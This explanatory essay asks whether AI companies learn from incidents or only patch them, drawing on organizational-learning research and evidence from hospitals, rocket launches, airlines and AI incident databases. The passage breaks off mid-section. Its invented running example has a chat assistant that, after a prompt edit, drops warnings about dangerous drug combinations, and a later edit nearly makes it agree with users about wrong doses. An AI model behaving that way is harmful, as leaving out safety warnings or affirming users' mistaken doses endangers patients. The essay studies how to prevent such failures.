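# Do AI Companies Learn from Incidents or Only Patch Them?

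## What would count as learning rather than patching?

AI companies often answer a public failure with a written explanation and a list of fixes. Some fixes prevent only that failure from recurring. Others change how the company builds, tests or releases its systems, which makes related failures less likely too. Management researchers have studied this difference since the 1970s under the name organizational learning, which means a lasting change in an organization's routines, designs or decisions that comes from experience.

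In a hypothetical case, an AI company runs a chat assistant that many people ask about medicines. On Monday, an engineer edits the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to make its answers shorter. The model shortens them partly by dropping warnings about drugs that people should not take together. Nobody at the company notices until Thursday, when a pharmacist posts examples online.

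The company could restore the old wording, add a line telling the model always to mention dangerous combinations, and apologize. That would take an hour and bring the warnings back. It could also ask how a one-line edit reached every user untested. Suppose it finds that new models go through a week of safety tests but prompt edits skip them, that the tests contain no questions about drug combinations, and that staff read user complaints once a week. It adds the missing questions, sets up a daily count of answers that carry warnings, and makes its release software reject any prompt edit that has not passed the tests. When another engineer later tries to make the assistant friendlier, the release software blocks an edit that would have led it to agree with users who had their doses wrong.

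### Incidents, triggers and causes

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm or a serious failure of service. Examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, include a driverless car that kills a pedestrian and a trading algorithm that sets off a market crash. Hospitals use the term "close call" for an event that could have hurt someone but, through luck or quick action, did not. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), a guide to investigating medical accidents, states that close calls occur 10 to 300 times as often as the harmful events they precede, so an organization that studies only harmful events misses most of the evidence available to it.

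A postmortem is a written account of an incident, usually by the organization responsible, that explains what happened, why, and what will change. A corrective action is a specific change the organization makes or promises to prevent another incident. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large online services, lists common reasons for writing a postmortem, including lost data, visible downtime, and monitoring failures, where a person had to find the problem because the automatic alarms did not.

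The trigger is the immediate event that set off an incident. A contributing cause is a condition that made the incident possible, worse or harder to notice. Google's *Example Postmortem*, a fictional example for training engineers, lists the two separately. In it, a search engine for Shakespeare's works goes down for 66 minutes after a new sonnet is discovered. The trigger is a sudden rush of visitors. The causes are the extreme load together with an old bug that leaks computing resources whenever someone searches for a word Shakespeare never used. In normal traffic, the bug had done too little damage for anyone to notice.

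Real outages also have both triggers and underlying causes. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of the outages and configuration changes another 31%, so about two thirds began when somebody released something. In a separate count of underlying causes, software faults made up 41%, development process failures 20%, and the behavior of complex systems 17%. Working on these causes would be more useful than releasing less. In the invented case, the prompt edit was the trigger, and the skipped tests, the missing questions and the weekly reading of complaints were contributing causes.

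A patch is a fix that stops the observed failure without changing the conditions that allowed it. Patching first is reasonable. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells engineers that "stopping the bleeding should be your first priority," and advises them to save logs and other evidence for the later search for causes. A company that restores the old wording at once does better than one that debates its release process while the assistant is still leaving out warnings. Whether the company also learns from the incident depends on what it does in the weeks after the patch.

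### Single-loop and double-loop learning

The best-known account of how organizations learn comes from the management scholars Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. *Organizational Learning II* (Argyris and Schön, 1996) starts from the idea that every regular way of working embodies a theory of the form "in situation S, to get consequence C, do A". That theory rests on assumptions that make A seem likely to work and values that make C worth having. The espoused theory, which people give when they explain what they do, often differs from the theory-in-use, which an observer would infer from watching them. On this account, an organization learns when its members look into a surprise on its behalf and its theory-in-use changes as a result.

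Before the incident, the invented company's theory-in-use was roughly that when a change affects only the wording of the prompt (S), the way to get better answers to users quickly (C) is to release it straight away (A). The company assumed that changes in wording were harmless, and it valued speed. Restoring the old prompt changes no part of this theory.

Single-loop learning changes the action or the assumptions but keeps the values. Sending prompt edits through the safety tests is single-loop learning, because the company has found a better way to get what it already wanted. Double-loop learning changes the values as well. The company would be doing this if it asked why prompt edits had skipped the tests, found that it judged its teams on how fast they shipped, and decided to accept slower releases in exchange for fewer harmful answers.

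Argyris's *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1982) explains single-loop and double-loop learning with a thermostat. A thermostat that turns the heat on and off to hold a room at 68 degrees is doing single-loop learning. One that could ask whether 68 was the right setting would be doing double-loop learning. The analogy understates single-loop learning, which can involve more than patching. A thermostat never changes its own program, but in the 1996 book's examples of single-loop learning, inspectors find a defective product and engineers then change both its specifications and the way the factory makes it.

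Changing an organization's values usually involves conflict. Argyris and Schön describe a chemical firm that sets up a research division in order to grow. The division invents things that the firm could exploit only by entering consumer markets it does not understand, so the goal of growth conflicts with the goal of predictable management. Argyris and Schön count the outcome as learning if the managers work out why each side holds its position and reset the firm's priorities accordingly. They do not count it if the chief executive simply overrules one camp or the camps settle on a truce, because nobody then understands the conflict any better. By the same standard, an AI company has not learned if its safety staff win an argument only because of that week's bad headlines, and it may well reverse the decision after a good quarter.

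Double-loop learning is not always better than single-loop learning. Argyris and Schön consider single-loop learning enough when an organization can correct an error within its existing values, and new values may be worse than the old ones. Argyris thought that the overwhelming majority of learning in organizations was single-loop. It would be unreasonable to demand a change of values after every outage. A changed theory-in-use is a fairer minimum, and it still rules out many cases. Argyris and Schön describe it as almost but not quite learning when nobody acts on an insight, or when only a few employees know about an improvement and it is lost when they leave. They say this kind of loss often happens at software companies.

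Employees who investigate a defect may find an inefficient process and repair it, but they are less likely to ask the more awkward question of why a group of colleagues, perhaps including themselves, watched the inefficiency grow. Argyris and Schön call the bad process a first-order error and the failure to question it a second-order error. (Studies of hospital work use similar terms, first-order and second-order problem solving, for the related difference between working around a problem and removing its cause.) In their example, a chief executive discovers that an innovation needs 275 sign-offs. It would be useful to ask the staff how long they had known about this and what had kept them from objecting. The invented AI company could ask its engineers how long they had known that prompt edits skipped the tests.

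### The trouble with "root cause"

Investigators commonly call the deepest contributing cause the root cause, and they call the search for it root cause analysis. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) object to this name in *The problem with root cause analysis* because it suggests a single cause, or very few, at the end of a chain, when accidents usually come from several conditions acting together. Some popular techniques encourage the same picture, such as the "five whys", in which investigators ask why something happened, then why that happened, and so on until they reach something that looks basic.

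The root cause investigators find depends on the question they start with. If they ask why the assistant dropped its warnings, they will trace the problem through the prompt edit to the skipped tests. Investigators who start with why the company took three days to notice will find that staff read complaints once a week. Neither is the sole root cause, and fixing only one leaves the other in place.

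Peerally and colleagues describe a real case in which a surgeon at a large hospital implanted the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol stressing the surgeon's personal responsibility for selecting the lens, ran a training program, improved its paperwork and put up a poster about double checks. A year later another surgeon implanted the wrong lens in another patient, and this time the surgeon had picked the lens. None of the hospital's listed measures would have kept a wrong lens out of the room.

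The usual reply is to keep the method but look for several contributing causes. The National Patient Safety Foundation makes the same complaint about the name, tells review teams not to stop at the first factor they find, and asks for evidence for each factor. Software engineers have taken the same approach. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017), an article on practice at Google, still recommends the five whys but calls for a plan that addresses every cause and every system that contributed to an outage.

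This answers the objection about the number of causes. It does less about another of Peerally and colleagues' worries, that investigators stop at "a cause of mutual convenience" and edit out whatever lies beyond their organization's remit or capacity to fix. A list of six technical factors can be as convenient as a single factor if none of the six involves deadlines, staffing or a decision by senior management. A formal method doesn't protect anyone from pressure either. *Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong* (Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2018) discusses a kidney transplant in which the anesthesiologist gave 30,000 units of a blood thinner instead of 3,000, and the patient lost the new kidney. An influential surgeon was furious, the hospital dismissed the anesthesiologist, and the analysis found no other fault. The hospital changed nothing else, so whatever had made a tenfold error easy remained.

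### Weak and strong fixes

Even when an investigation explains the causes of an incident well, it can lead to a weak fix, such as a poster on a wall. To guard against this, the National Patient Safety Foundation recommends the action hierarchy, a ranking of fixes that the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed in 2001 from a similar scale for worker safety. The hierarchy ranks fixes largely by how much they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. The AI examples in the table continue the invented case.

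| Level | Examples from hospitals | Example for the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Training, a new policy, a warning label, a second person checking a calculation | Remind engineers that a prompt edit can affect medical answers |
| Intermediate | A checklist, computer alerts for dangerous drug combinations, extra staff at busy times | Alert staff when the share of answers with warnings falls |
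| Stronger | Tubes that physically fit only the right connector, one model of pump throughout the hospital, fewer steps in a process | Make the release software refuse any prompt edit that has not passed the tests |

The foundation accepts weaker actions as stopgaps and says that training and policy changes are often necessary, though unlikely to be enough alone. It wants every review to produce at least one intermediate or stronger action. The hospital with the wrong lenses chose almost entirely weaker actions.

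Applying the hierarchy to AI takes some judgment, because it puts software changes in the middle and nearly everything an AI company does is a software change. It works better to rank each fix by how much it depends on someone, or a model, doing the right thing. A release system that refuses untested edits is software, but it works like the tube that fits only one connector, because it blocks the edit even when the engineer is tired or in a hurry. An extra line in the system prompt is also software, but it probably belongs near the bottom with memos, because it works only if the model follows it.

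The ranking is less certain than its tidy layout suggests. Peerally and Dixon-Woods point out that nobody has properly evaluated the approach in health care, and they put more emphasis on whether a fix matches the cause it is meant to address. A fix can be judged on both its strength and its match to the cause. If the invented company had locked its release system but left drug combinations out of the tests, it would have had a very strong barrier that still let the harmful edit through.

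### Five tests

Put together, these ideas give five questions to ask about any response to an incident.

1. Cause: does the account go beyond the trigger to why the failure was possible and why it went unnoticed?
2. Action: how strong is the fix?
3. Scope: does the fix cover the whole class of failure?
4. Follow-through: did the organization carry out the fix and check its effect?
5. Recurrence: did the same contributing cause return, relative to the amount of use?

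A good postmortem can settle the questions about cause, action and scope when it is published. Follow-through and recurrence can only be judged from later evidence, so even an excellent postmortem cannot show by itself that a company has learned.

Google's reviewers ask whether the root cause in a draft was "sufficiently deep", but no fixed depth would satisfy them. A rough check is whether the stated cause already existed the day before the incident, as the skipped tests did and the prompt edit did not. "An engineer made a mistake" is not a sufficient cause, even if it is true. The National Patient Safety Foundation treats a finding of human error as a sign that the review itself has gone wrong, because another person in the same position could make the same error. The slow discovery needs its own explanation, which many accounts leave out. Lunney and colleagues recommend that engineers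 ask separately whether they could have detected the problem sooner, understood it sooner and reversed it faster.

Corrective actions can be judged by where they rank in the hierarchy, as long as they also match the cause. A postmortem whose dozen corrective actions are all reminders and reviews is weaker than one with a single barrier in the right place.

Scope is harder to judge, because a fix can be too wide as well as too narrow. An alarm that sounds only when drug warnings disappear would catch only a repeat of Monday's failure. Lunney and colleagues warn against this kind of monitoring because, as a colleague of theirs put it, incidents rarely repeat but sometimes "rhyme". A promise to improve safety across all products is too wide, because nobody could check whether the company had kept it. Lunney and colleagues advise wording each action so that it is specific and has a clear end,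 while aiming it at a whole group of failures. Their example of bad wording is "Investigate monitoring for this scenario", which they replace with a call for an alert whenever the service returns errors to more than 1% of requests, whatever the reason. The invented company meets the same standard when it tests every prompt edit, including edits that have nothing to do with medicine.

Lunney and colleagues found that the most common shortcoming in thousands of Google postmortems was a lack of follow-up. Urgent tasks got done faster than minor ones on average, but among the tasks still open, those in the second-highest urgency class had waited almost as long as the trivial ones. Hospitals do little better, carrying out between 45% and 70% of the actions their investigations recommend, according to estimates cited by Peerally and colleagues. The made-up Shakespeare postmortem is marked "complete",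 although six of its nine actions are still to do.

The National Patient Safety Foundation wants each action to have a set date and one named person responsible for it, with the authority to act. It also separates process measures, which confirm that a change happened, from outcome measures, which show whether it worked. If a hospital wants staff to clean their hands more often, its process measure might be to watch 100 encounters with patients over a week and expect clean hands in 95 of them. The outcome measure would be a 20% fall in the infections that staff pass on. For the AI company, the process measure is the share of prompt edits that went through the tests, and the outcome measure is how often answers leave out a warning they should contain. Without such figures, an outsider has only the company's own account of how it acts, which Argyris and Schön call its espoused theory.

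Recurrence here means a later incident that shares a contributing cause with an earlier one, even if its trigger differs. If the friendlier prompt had gone out untested in the spring and led users to take wrong doses, that would have been a recurrence, even though no drug warning went missing and a different engineer made the edit. Someone counting headlines would miss the connection.

A count also misleads when exposure changes. Exposure is the amount of use, in requests, miles or users, over which incidents are counted. Suppose an assistant has two serious incidents in its first 100 million conversations and three in the next 600 million. The count has gone up by half, but the rate has dropped from 2 per 100 million to 0.5. Growth can still mean that each incident affects more people. Lunney and colleagues remark that if a service succeeds and its owners leave a fault unrepaired, the next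 outage will be larger.

A period without incidents is weaker evidence that a fix worked than it seems. If the company's fix did nothing, the same assistant would keep its original rate of 2 incidents per 100 million conversations, and we would expect one incident over the next 50 million. If incidents are independent and occur at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is e⁻¹, or about 37%. After such a clean record, the company would be tempted to credit the fix. Argyris and Schön, borrowing a term from the organization theorist James March, call this superstitious learning, in which people take one event for the cause of another because it came first.

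A company may have learned from an incident even if it recurs. Some fixes aim to make the next failure shorter or milder, and they can succeed even if the failure returns. If the assistant drops its warnings again and staff spot the problem within hours from the daily count, the company has failed to prevent the incident but has become much better at noticing it.

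## How well do organizations in other industries learn from failure?

Researchers who observe people at work tend to report that organizations rarely learn from failure, while those who analyze accident records statistically tend to report that they do. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) points out this disagreement and traces part of it to a flaw in the usual statistical methods. The evidence on both sides comes from hospitals, rocket launches, airlines and software companies, and it gives some idea of how much learning to expect from an AI company.

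### Small failures in good hospitals

*Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) draws on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals. The researchers chose eight of them for their reputation for excellent nursing, so if anything the results should overstate how well hospitals in general learn from failure.

The nurses encountered 194 failures. Tucker and Edmondson classed 28 as errors, meaning that someone did a task incorrectly or unnecessarily when the information to avoid it already existed. The other 166 were problems, in which something a nurse needed was missing or something got in the way. For instance, a medication had not arrived, or the kitchen had sent a regular meal to a diabetic patient. None of these problems was technically hard to fix.

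Tucker and Edmondson call working around a problem first-order problem solving, and acting on its cause second-order problem solving. They counted a response as second-order even if the nurse only told a manager or the department responsible. Only 7% of nurses' responses to problems met this definition. In the other 93%, nurses did what the patient needed and told nobody.

One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit, including extra sets for colleagues. The patients got clean beds, but the other unit now had less linen, and whoever was responsible for stocking it learned nothing from the shortage. Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of every eight-hour shift on workarounds like this.

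In Tucker and Edmondson's example of a better response, a new intensive-care nurse moved a sleeping two-year-old to the cancer ward and left the child on a specialized bed that intensive care needed back. The cancer nurse returned the bed and phoned the intensive-care manager so the manager could talk to the new nurse and prevent a repeat. Such a call was unusual, and the cancer nurse began it by saying she did not want to get anyone in trouble. Even so, the call probably led to a reminder, which ranks near the bottom of the action hierarchy.

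The nurses were neither lazy nor incompetent. Nine out of ten of those observed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average. Tucker and Edmondson instead blame three traits that hospitals admire:

- **Individual vigilance.** Hospitals teach nurses to take personal responsibility for solving whatever comes up. A nurse who does this well fixes the problem alone, and the process that caused it stays as it was.
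- **Efficiency.** Nurses are expensive and scarce, so hospitals staff their units with no slack. That leaves no time to find out why the linen ran out.
- **Empowerment.** Units that run without close supervision have fewer managers around. Most of the problems began in a handover of information or materials, often from another department, and a manager has more standing than a nurse to sort those out.

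Most of the nurses interviewed thought their manager expected them to cope alone. Tucker and Edmondson conclude that a hospital that wants to learn should value the "noisy complainer", who finds more linen when it runs out and also tells the manager and the supply department about the shortage.

The 7% figure may be too low, because an observer on a shift would miss a nurse who raised the problem at a meeting the following week. But it counts attempts to draw attention to a cause, and some of those must have come to nothing. One nurse said that colleagues used to suggest changes but had given up because nobody seemed to listen.

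### Serious failures with a formal investigation

Missing linen may be too minor to investigate, but many hospitals must carry out a root cause analysis when a patient is seriously harmed. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined all 302 analyses that one 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State conducted between 2001 and 2008. A team of six to eight people, including doctors and nurses from each department involved, typically interviewed those present and agreed on a report within 30 to 60 days. The report went to a committee of the hospital's board and to the state.

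In 196 of the 302 cases, the team proposed no solutions. The remaining 106 analyses produced 499 proposals, or 4.7 each. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 731, but its percentages match 499.)

| Proposed solution | Share of 499 |
|---|---|
| Training | 20.0% |
| Process change | 19.6% |
| Policy reinforcement | 15.2% |
| Policy change | 8.8% |
| Counselling | 6.8% |
| Forms and paperwork | 5.6% |
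| Change to the physical environment | 4.8% |
| Change to computer systems | 4.6% |
| Everything else | 14.4% |

Training, counselling and the two kinds of policy work make up about half the list. Changes to the building, equipment or computers make up less than a tenth. The patient had died in 41 of the 106 cases.

Policy reinforcement means reminding staff of an existing rule. After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team concluded that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence" and attributed the event partly to human error. Its solution was to re-emphasize the policy at two meetings.

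The hospital analyzed all 25 cases of objects left inside patients during the eight years. There were also 13 errors in giving medication and nine surgeries or procedures at the wrong site. Kellogg and colleagues think the events kept happening because the solutions were weak.

That is plausible, but their data cannot show it. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so 25 forgotten objects in eight years is roughly one per 11,000 operations, and no hospital brings that rate to zero. Nobody knows what the rate would have been without the analyses. The records also don't show which proposals the hospital carried out, so we can't distinguish proposals that didn't work from good ones that were never implemented. The study does show that a hospital can investigate the same kind of accident repeatedly, on schedule and with senior people present, and still propose mostly reminders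 and lessons.

Software companies are more similar to AI companies, and their engineers usually write postmortems voluntarily. In *Learning From Lessons Learned*, Sillito and Pope (2024) read 13 public incident reports from companies including GitHub, Cloudflare, Slack and Epic Games, and interviewed seven people with experience of the process. Their findings are preliminary and the sample is small. The sample is also probably favorable, because a company that publishes a detailed report has likely taken some care over it.

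The reports were fairly good at explaining causes. They contained 50 explicit lessons, only 14 of which concerned the company's core systems. Another 12 were about how staff had responded to the incident and seven were about monitoring and alarms, so the engineers had looked at why the failure lasted as well as why it began. The follow-up was weaker. The reports gave no planned action for 21 of the 50 lessons, although the company may have recorded some elsewhere. One interviewee thought it unreasonable to expect a team to complete everything it had planned in a postmortem, because the plans compete with work already on the schedule. Another had found cases where changes made after one incident led to new incidents.

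Sillito and Pope also saw little sign of a formal process for learning across incidents. Companies often wrote a report to prevent one particular incident from recurring. One exception was an organization that had released several faulty updates and written a separate postmortem for each. An interviewee there told her engineers to read all the postmortems together and list the ways in which the test environment differed from the real one. Contributing causes of this kind can be easy to miss in a single postmortem.

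The study grew out of a team lunch at a large technology company in the winter of 2018. A configuration change had caused a failure that affected millions of users, and the engineers had summed up the lesson as "configuration is code", meaning roughly that a change to settings deserves the same care as a change to the program. They complained that configuration changes kept causing incidents even though the company had fixed each specific fault. They then designed a tool that would build the lesson into the way everyone at the company changed settings, and one of them wrote up the design for management. Five years later, nobody had started work on it. The engineers had understood the cause and designed a strong fix for the whole class of failure, but the company had not followed through. Nobody could have learned that from the original incident report.

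### Rocket launches

The best-known evidence that organizations learn from failure comes from spaceflight. *Failing to Learn?*, a 2010 paper by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, studied orbital launches by government programs and commercial operators. According to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary of the paper in strategy+business, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Launches are convenient to study because their failures are hard to hide or dispute.

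Madsen and Desai estimated how the chance of a failed launch depended on an organization's earlier record. Organizations that had failed before were less likely to fail on a later launch than those that had not, while past successes brought little measurable benefit. They also estimated that organizations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure a year later, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. If those rates held steady, knowledge from a failure would take almost six years to fall by half, compared with about eight months for knowledge from a success.

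Two space shuttle flights show how differently an organization can respond to success and failure. In 2002 a piece of foam insulation broke off during the launch of *Atlantis* and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission went ahead safely, and NASA counted it as a success and did little to investigate. The following year foam broke off *Columbia* during launch, and the shuttle was destroyed, killing its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. In a 2010 University of Colorado Denver news release, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, Desai advised organizations to study small failures and near misses instead of waiting for a major failure.

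If the result is right, it is encouraging for AI companies, which have had many public failures to learn from. It also conflicts with what Tucker and Edmondson saw in hospitals. The conflict could come from the statistics or from the different settings, since a lost rocket gets far more attention than missing linen.

### How random data can look like learning

Many studies of this kind, including Madsen and Desai's, use some version of the same equation:

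chance of failure at the next attempt = *a* + *b* × (earlier successes) + *c* × (earlier failures)

Researchers use regression to find the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit an organization's history. If *c* is negative, each past failure seems to make the next one less likely, which researchers call learning from failure.

Bennett and Snyder tested the equation on 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a 1% chance of failing regardless of what had happened before, so there was no learning to detect. The regression still gave a negative *c* and a positive *b*, and both were statistically significant. Each failure appeared to reduce the chance of another by about three percentage points, which is impossible because the true chance was always 1%.

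A hypothetical rocket company launches ten times and fails on the fifth and tenth attempts. Its failure rate is one in five in both halves of its history, so it has not improved.

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier successes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Earlier failures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
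| Failed? | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |

Because the equation includes the number of earlier failures, it effectively compares attempts that share that number. Attempts 1 to 5 all have zero earlier failures, and only attempt 5 fails, when the count of successes is at its highest. The failure has to come last, because once the company fails, its next attempt has one earlier failure and belongs to the next group. A line fitted to the group therefore has to slope upward, as if every success made a failure more likely. In this example, the slope is 20 percentage points per success for both attempts 1 to 5 and attempts 6 to 10.

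Over all ten attempts, though, the risk has not gone up. The regression can fit both a risk that climbs with every success and a record that stays level only if the risk drops after each failure. Here it gives *b* = +0.20 and *c* = −0.80. Someone reading the output would conclude that the company learns a great deal from failure and gets careless after success. Bennett and Snyder call this the induced slope effect. It occurs even when the failures are unevenly spaced, because every group ends with a failure, except possibly the last. If the record ends with a success, the last group has no failure and its slope is zero.

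There is a second problem, which makes these false results look more certain than they should. Suppose an organization with a constant failure rate *p* has made *t* attempts. On average it would have had *pt* failures. If it has been lucky and had *z* fewer, the two counts are:

earlier failures = *pt* − *z*
earlier successes = (1 − *p*)*t* + *z*

So if organizations don't learn, the counts reflect only the number of attempts and accumulated luck. Statisticians call accumulated luck a random walk. Each piece of good or bad luck stays in the total permanently, so the total can drift further and further from zero. Ordinary significance tests assume that the effects of past chance events fade. When they don't, a result that should occur by chance 5% of the time occurs much more often, and in Bennett and Snyder's simulated data it occurred closer to half the time. Econometricians have long known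 this as the unit root problem.

Bennett and Snyder propose counting only failures, over a fixed number of recent attempts. Counting one kind of outcome removes the induced slope, and using a fixed window keeps chance variation from accumulating. They also tested this method on simulated data. When the data contained no learning, the estimated effect averaged zero. When each failure in the last five attempts lowered the risk of failure by one percentage point, the estimates averaged that value.

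The next test used real surgical data from a national database that records the date of every liver transplant in the United States and the date of any death. It covered 111,719 operations from 1989 to 2011, and about 1% of the patients died within a day. The old method was applied to the 99 transplant centers whose full history was available. There, each earlier death seemed to cut later patients' risk by 0.17 percentage points, a highly significant result. But when deaths were assigned to patients at random, so that the data could not contain any learning, the same method showed a cut of 0.35 points, about twice as large.

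The corrected method, applied to all the centers, showed no learning. If anything, a patient was more likely to die within a day of surgery, by about 0.7 percentage points, if the center's previous patient had also died within a day. That is a large increase on a risk of 1%, although the estimate is imprecise. Earlier deaths among the previous ten transplants generally made no difference. Consecutive deaths may be linked because the same staffing or equipment problem affected both patients, but the study did not test this.

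Bennett and Snyder caution that this doesn't prove that organizations never learn from failure. Their corrected test can miss slower learning because it covers only the next few operations. Transplants at a center were about nine days apart on average, so ten of them took roughly three months. The New York hospital needed one or two months just to finish a root cause analysis. A center that spent half a year redesigning its procedures after a death could have learned a lot without the test detecting it.

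The criticism casts doubt on the launch study but does not overturn it. Madsen and Desai used counts of both successes and failures, and their main result, that organizations learn from failure but little from success, resembles the pattern that appears in random data. But Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyze the launches, and they note that the extra controls in individual studies may weaken the problem. Madsen and Desai also allowed old knowledge to fade, which probably reduces the effect of accumulated luck. Their result needs to be reanalyzed before anyone relies on it, and the figures of 89% and 34% call for particular caution because they come from the same kind of model.

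### What airlines learned from

Airlines are the clearest case of an industry that became safer. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reproduces accident rates for individual US carriers. American Airlines' rate fell from 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 to 3.8 in 1981–86, and Delta's fell from 10.9 to 1.6. Better aircraft and stricter regulation could explain much of the fall, so these rates do not show how much any airline learned from its own accidents.

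To separate the two, Haunschild and Sullivan looked at differences between airlines. They collected 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 US carriers from 1983 to 1997, sorted the causes in the federal reports into 23 categories, and asked whether it helped an airline to have had events with varied causes. They measured variety with an index:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of an airline's recorded causes that fall into category *i*. *H* is 0 if all the causes fall into one category, and 1.39 if there are four causes in four different categories.

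Airlines whose accidents and incidents had more varied causes over the previous three years went on to have fewer of them. The average rate was about 4 per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within single events was associated with a rate about 0.9 lower, and the same increase across an airline's separate events with a rate about 1.7 lower.

An airline executive told Haunschild and Sullivan about two accidents the airline had within a year. In one, a pilot took off without having the plane de-iced. In the other, mechanics fixed an engine warning light but forgot to put the engine covers back, and both engines lost oil in flight. Treated separately, the accidents call for reminders to pilots and to mechanics. Because the two accidents looked so different, the airline searched for a common cause and found that it had pushed staff so hard to leave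 on time that people in both jobs were cutting corners. By the definition used here, the second accident was a recurrence of the first, but a list of triggers would not have shown that.

Repeated events with the same cause helped airlines much less. Haunschild and Sullivan found that having had more of them did not reduce an airline's later events with that cause, except when the events had only a single cause.

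The largest airlines did not benefit from variety. They seemed to improve as the whole industry gained experience, perhaps through new technology, regulation and other companies' accidents. They were also much safer to begin with, at 1.2 events per 100,000 departures compared with 8.8 for the medium-sized regional carriers.

Bennett and Snyder include Haunschild and Sullivan's study among those that use a similar model, and they showed that its pairing of a count of past failures with an organization's age can also make organizations appear to learn when they have not. The finding about variety is less exposed to this problem because it does not rest on a count of failures, and a three-year window is closer to the recommended method than a lifetime total. But airlines with more varied causes also tended to have had more events, and the two are hard to separate completely. A long list of causes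 may also reflect a thorough investigation, in which case the investigating, rather than the variety, might be what made the airline safer.

### The baseline for AI companies

NASA's history shows that even a famous investigation doesn't guarantee that an organization will learn from failure. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded soon after liftoff in January 1986, and *Columbia* was lost 17 years later. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *On Challenger Anniversary We Need to Remember Lessons* (2016), the investigations found that both accidents "were preventable for similar reasons." NASA lost *Columbia* despite having some of the most capable engineers in the country and a written account of what went wrong in the first accident, which killed seven people.

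A published postmortem with a list of fixes is weak evidence that an organization has learned, because we would also expect one from an organization that is going to repeat the failure. An AI company that investigates an incident, promises better training and review, and then repeats the incident is doing about as well as a respected teaching hospital. That is a reason to keep expectations modest, but it doesn't excuse the company much, because software can often block a dangerous step automatically, while a hospital has to rely on someone remembering to avoid it.

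Bennett and Snyder had data on more than 100,000 operations, with an unambiguous outcome and the exact date of each death, and still could not settle whether transplant centers learn. A count of an AI company's public incidents provides far less evidence. It is more informative to track a particular contributing cause, as the airline did with its pressure to leave on time, and check whether the company changed it and whether it contributed to another incident with a different trigger.

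## What do AI incident databases show about responses and recurrence?

Airlines can learn from each other's accidents because investigators publish detailed accounts of them. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argued that AI companies had no shared record of this kind and so kept making the same mistakes in designing, building and deploying their systems. The paper presented the AI Incident Database as the remedy. The database's website cites the model of air travel, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry keeps examining its own failures.

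The database and two similar collections now hold thousands of entries. If AI companies learn from their own or other companies' incidents, some sign of it might appear in those entries.

### How the databases collect incidents

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news story or other public document through a web form. An editor then decides whether it describes a new incident or one already in the collection, so a single entry can hold dozens of reports about the same event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to include an event if it allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone and probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors record allegations without judging whether they are true.

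The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public, and it covers simpler algorithms as well as AI. The third collection is the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. It follows news media around the world and updates in near real time. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions behind the three. The OECD calls an event an incident only if it caused harm, while the other two also accept events that could have caused harm. The same near miss could therefore be an incident in one collection and not in another.

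In aviation, specialist teams investigate accidents and write the official record. The AI incident databases have no investigators and depend on what other people publish, which is mostly news. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, point out that journalists favor surprising or controversial failures, and that few of the resulting stories reach the AI Incident Database, almost all of them in English. A handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each. One contributor said they stopped looking for more articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. Seven entries concern police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings, and the researchers suspect that this partly reflects a few editors' interests.

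Atherton and McGregor tell the database's editors to leave out ordinary service outages, even if thousands of users complain, unless an outage did serious damage such as interrupting emergency care. That makes sense for a record of harm, but it means a fault could take down the same AI service every month without ever appearing in the database.

### What the news reports after an incident

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies of responses. It covers 9,705 entries from the three databases, 7,027 of them from the OECD's monitor, with one news article for each. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read each article and listed every step anyone had taken after the incident. It found none in 2,803 articles, and a formatting problem lost nine more. The model then gave each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five labels from a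 list of 32 types of response.

One article was about disturbing videos in YouTube's app for children. The model extracted nine actions from it, including an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels and the use of machine learning to find harmful videos. It also counted YouTube's assurance that it acts quickly whenever it finds inappropriate content, although this describes no new action.

The shares below are the lowest and highest among the three databases. An entry can count in several rows.

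| Response reported in the article | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction of the system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
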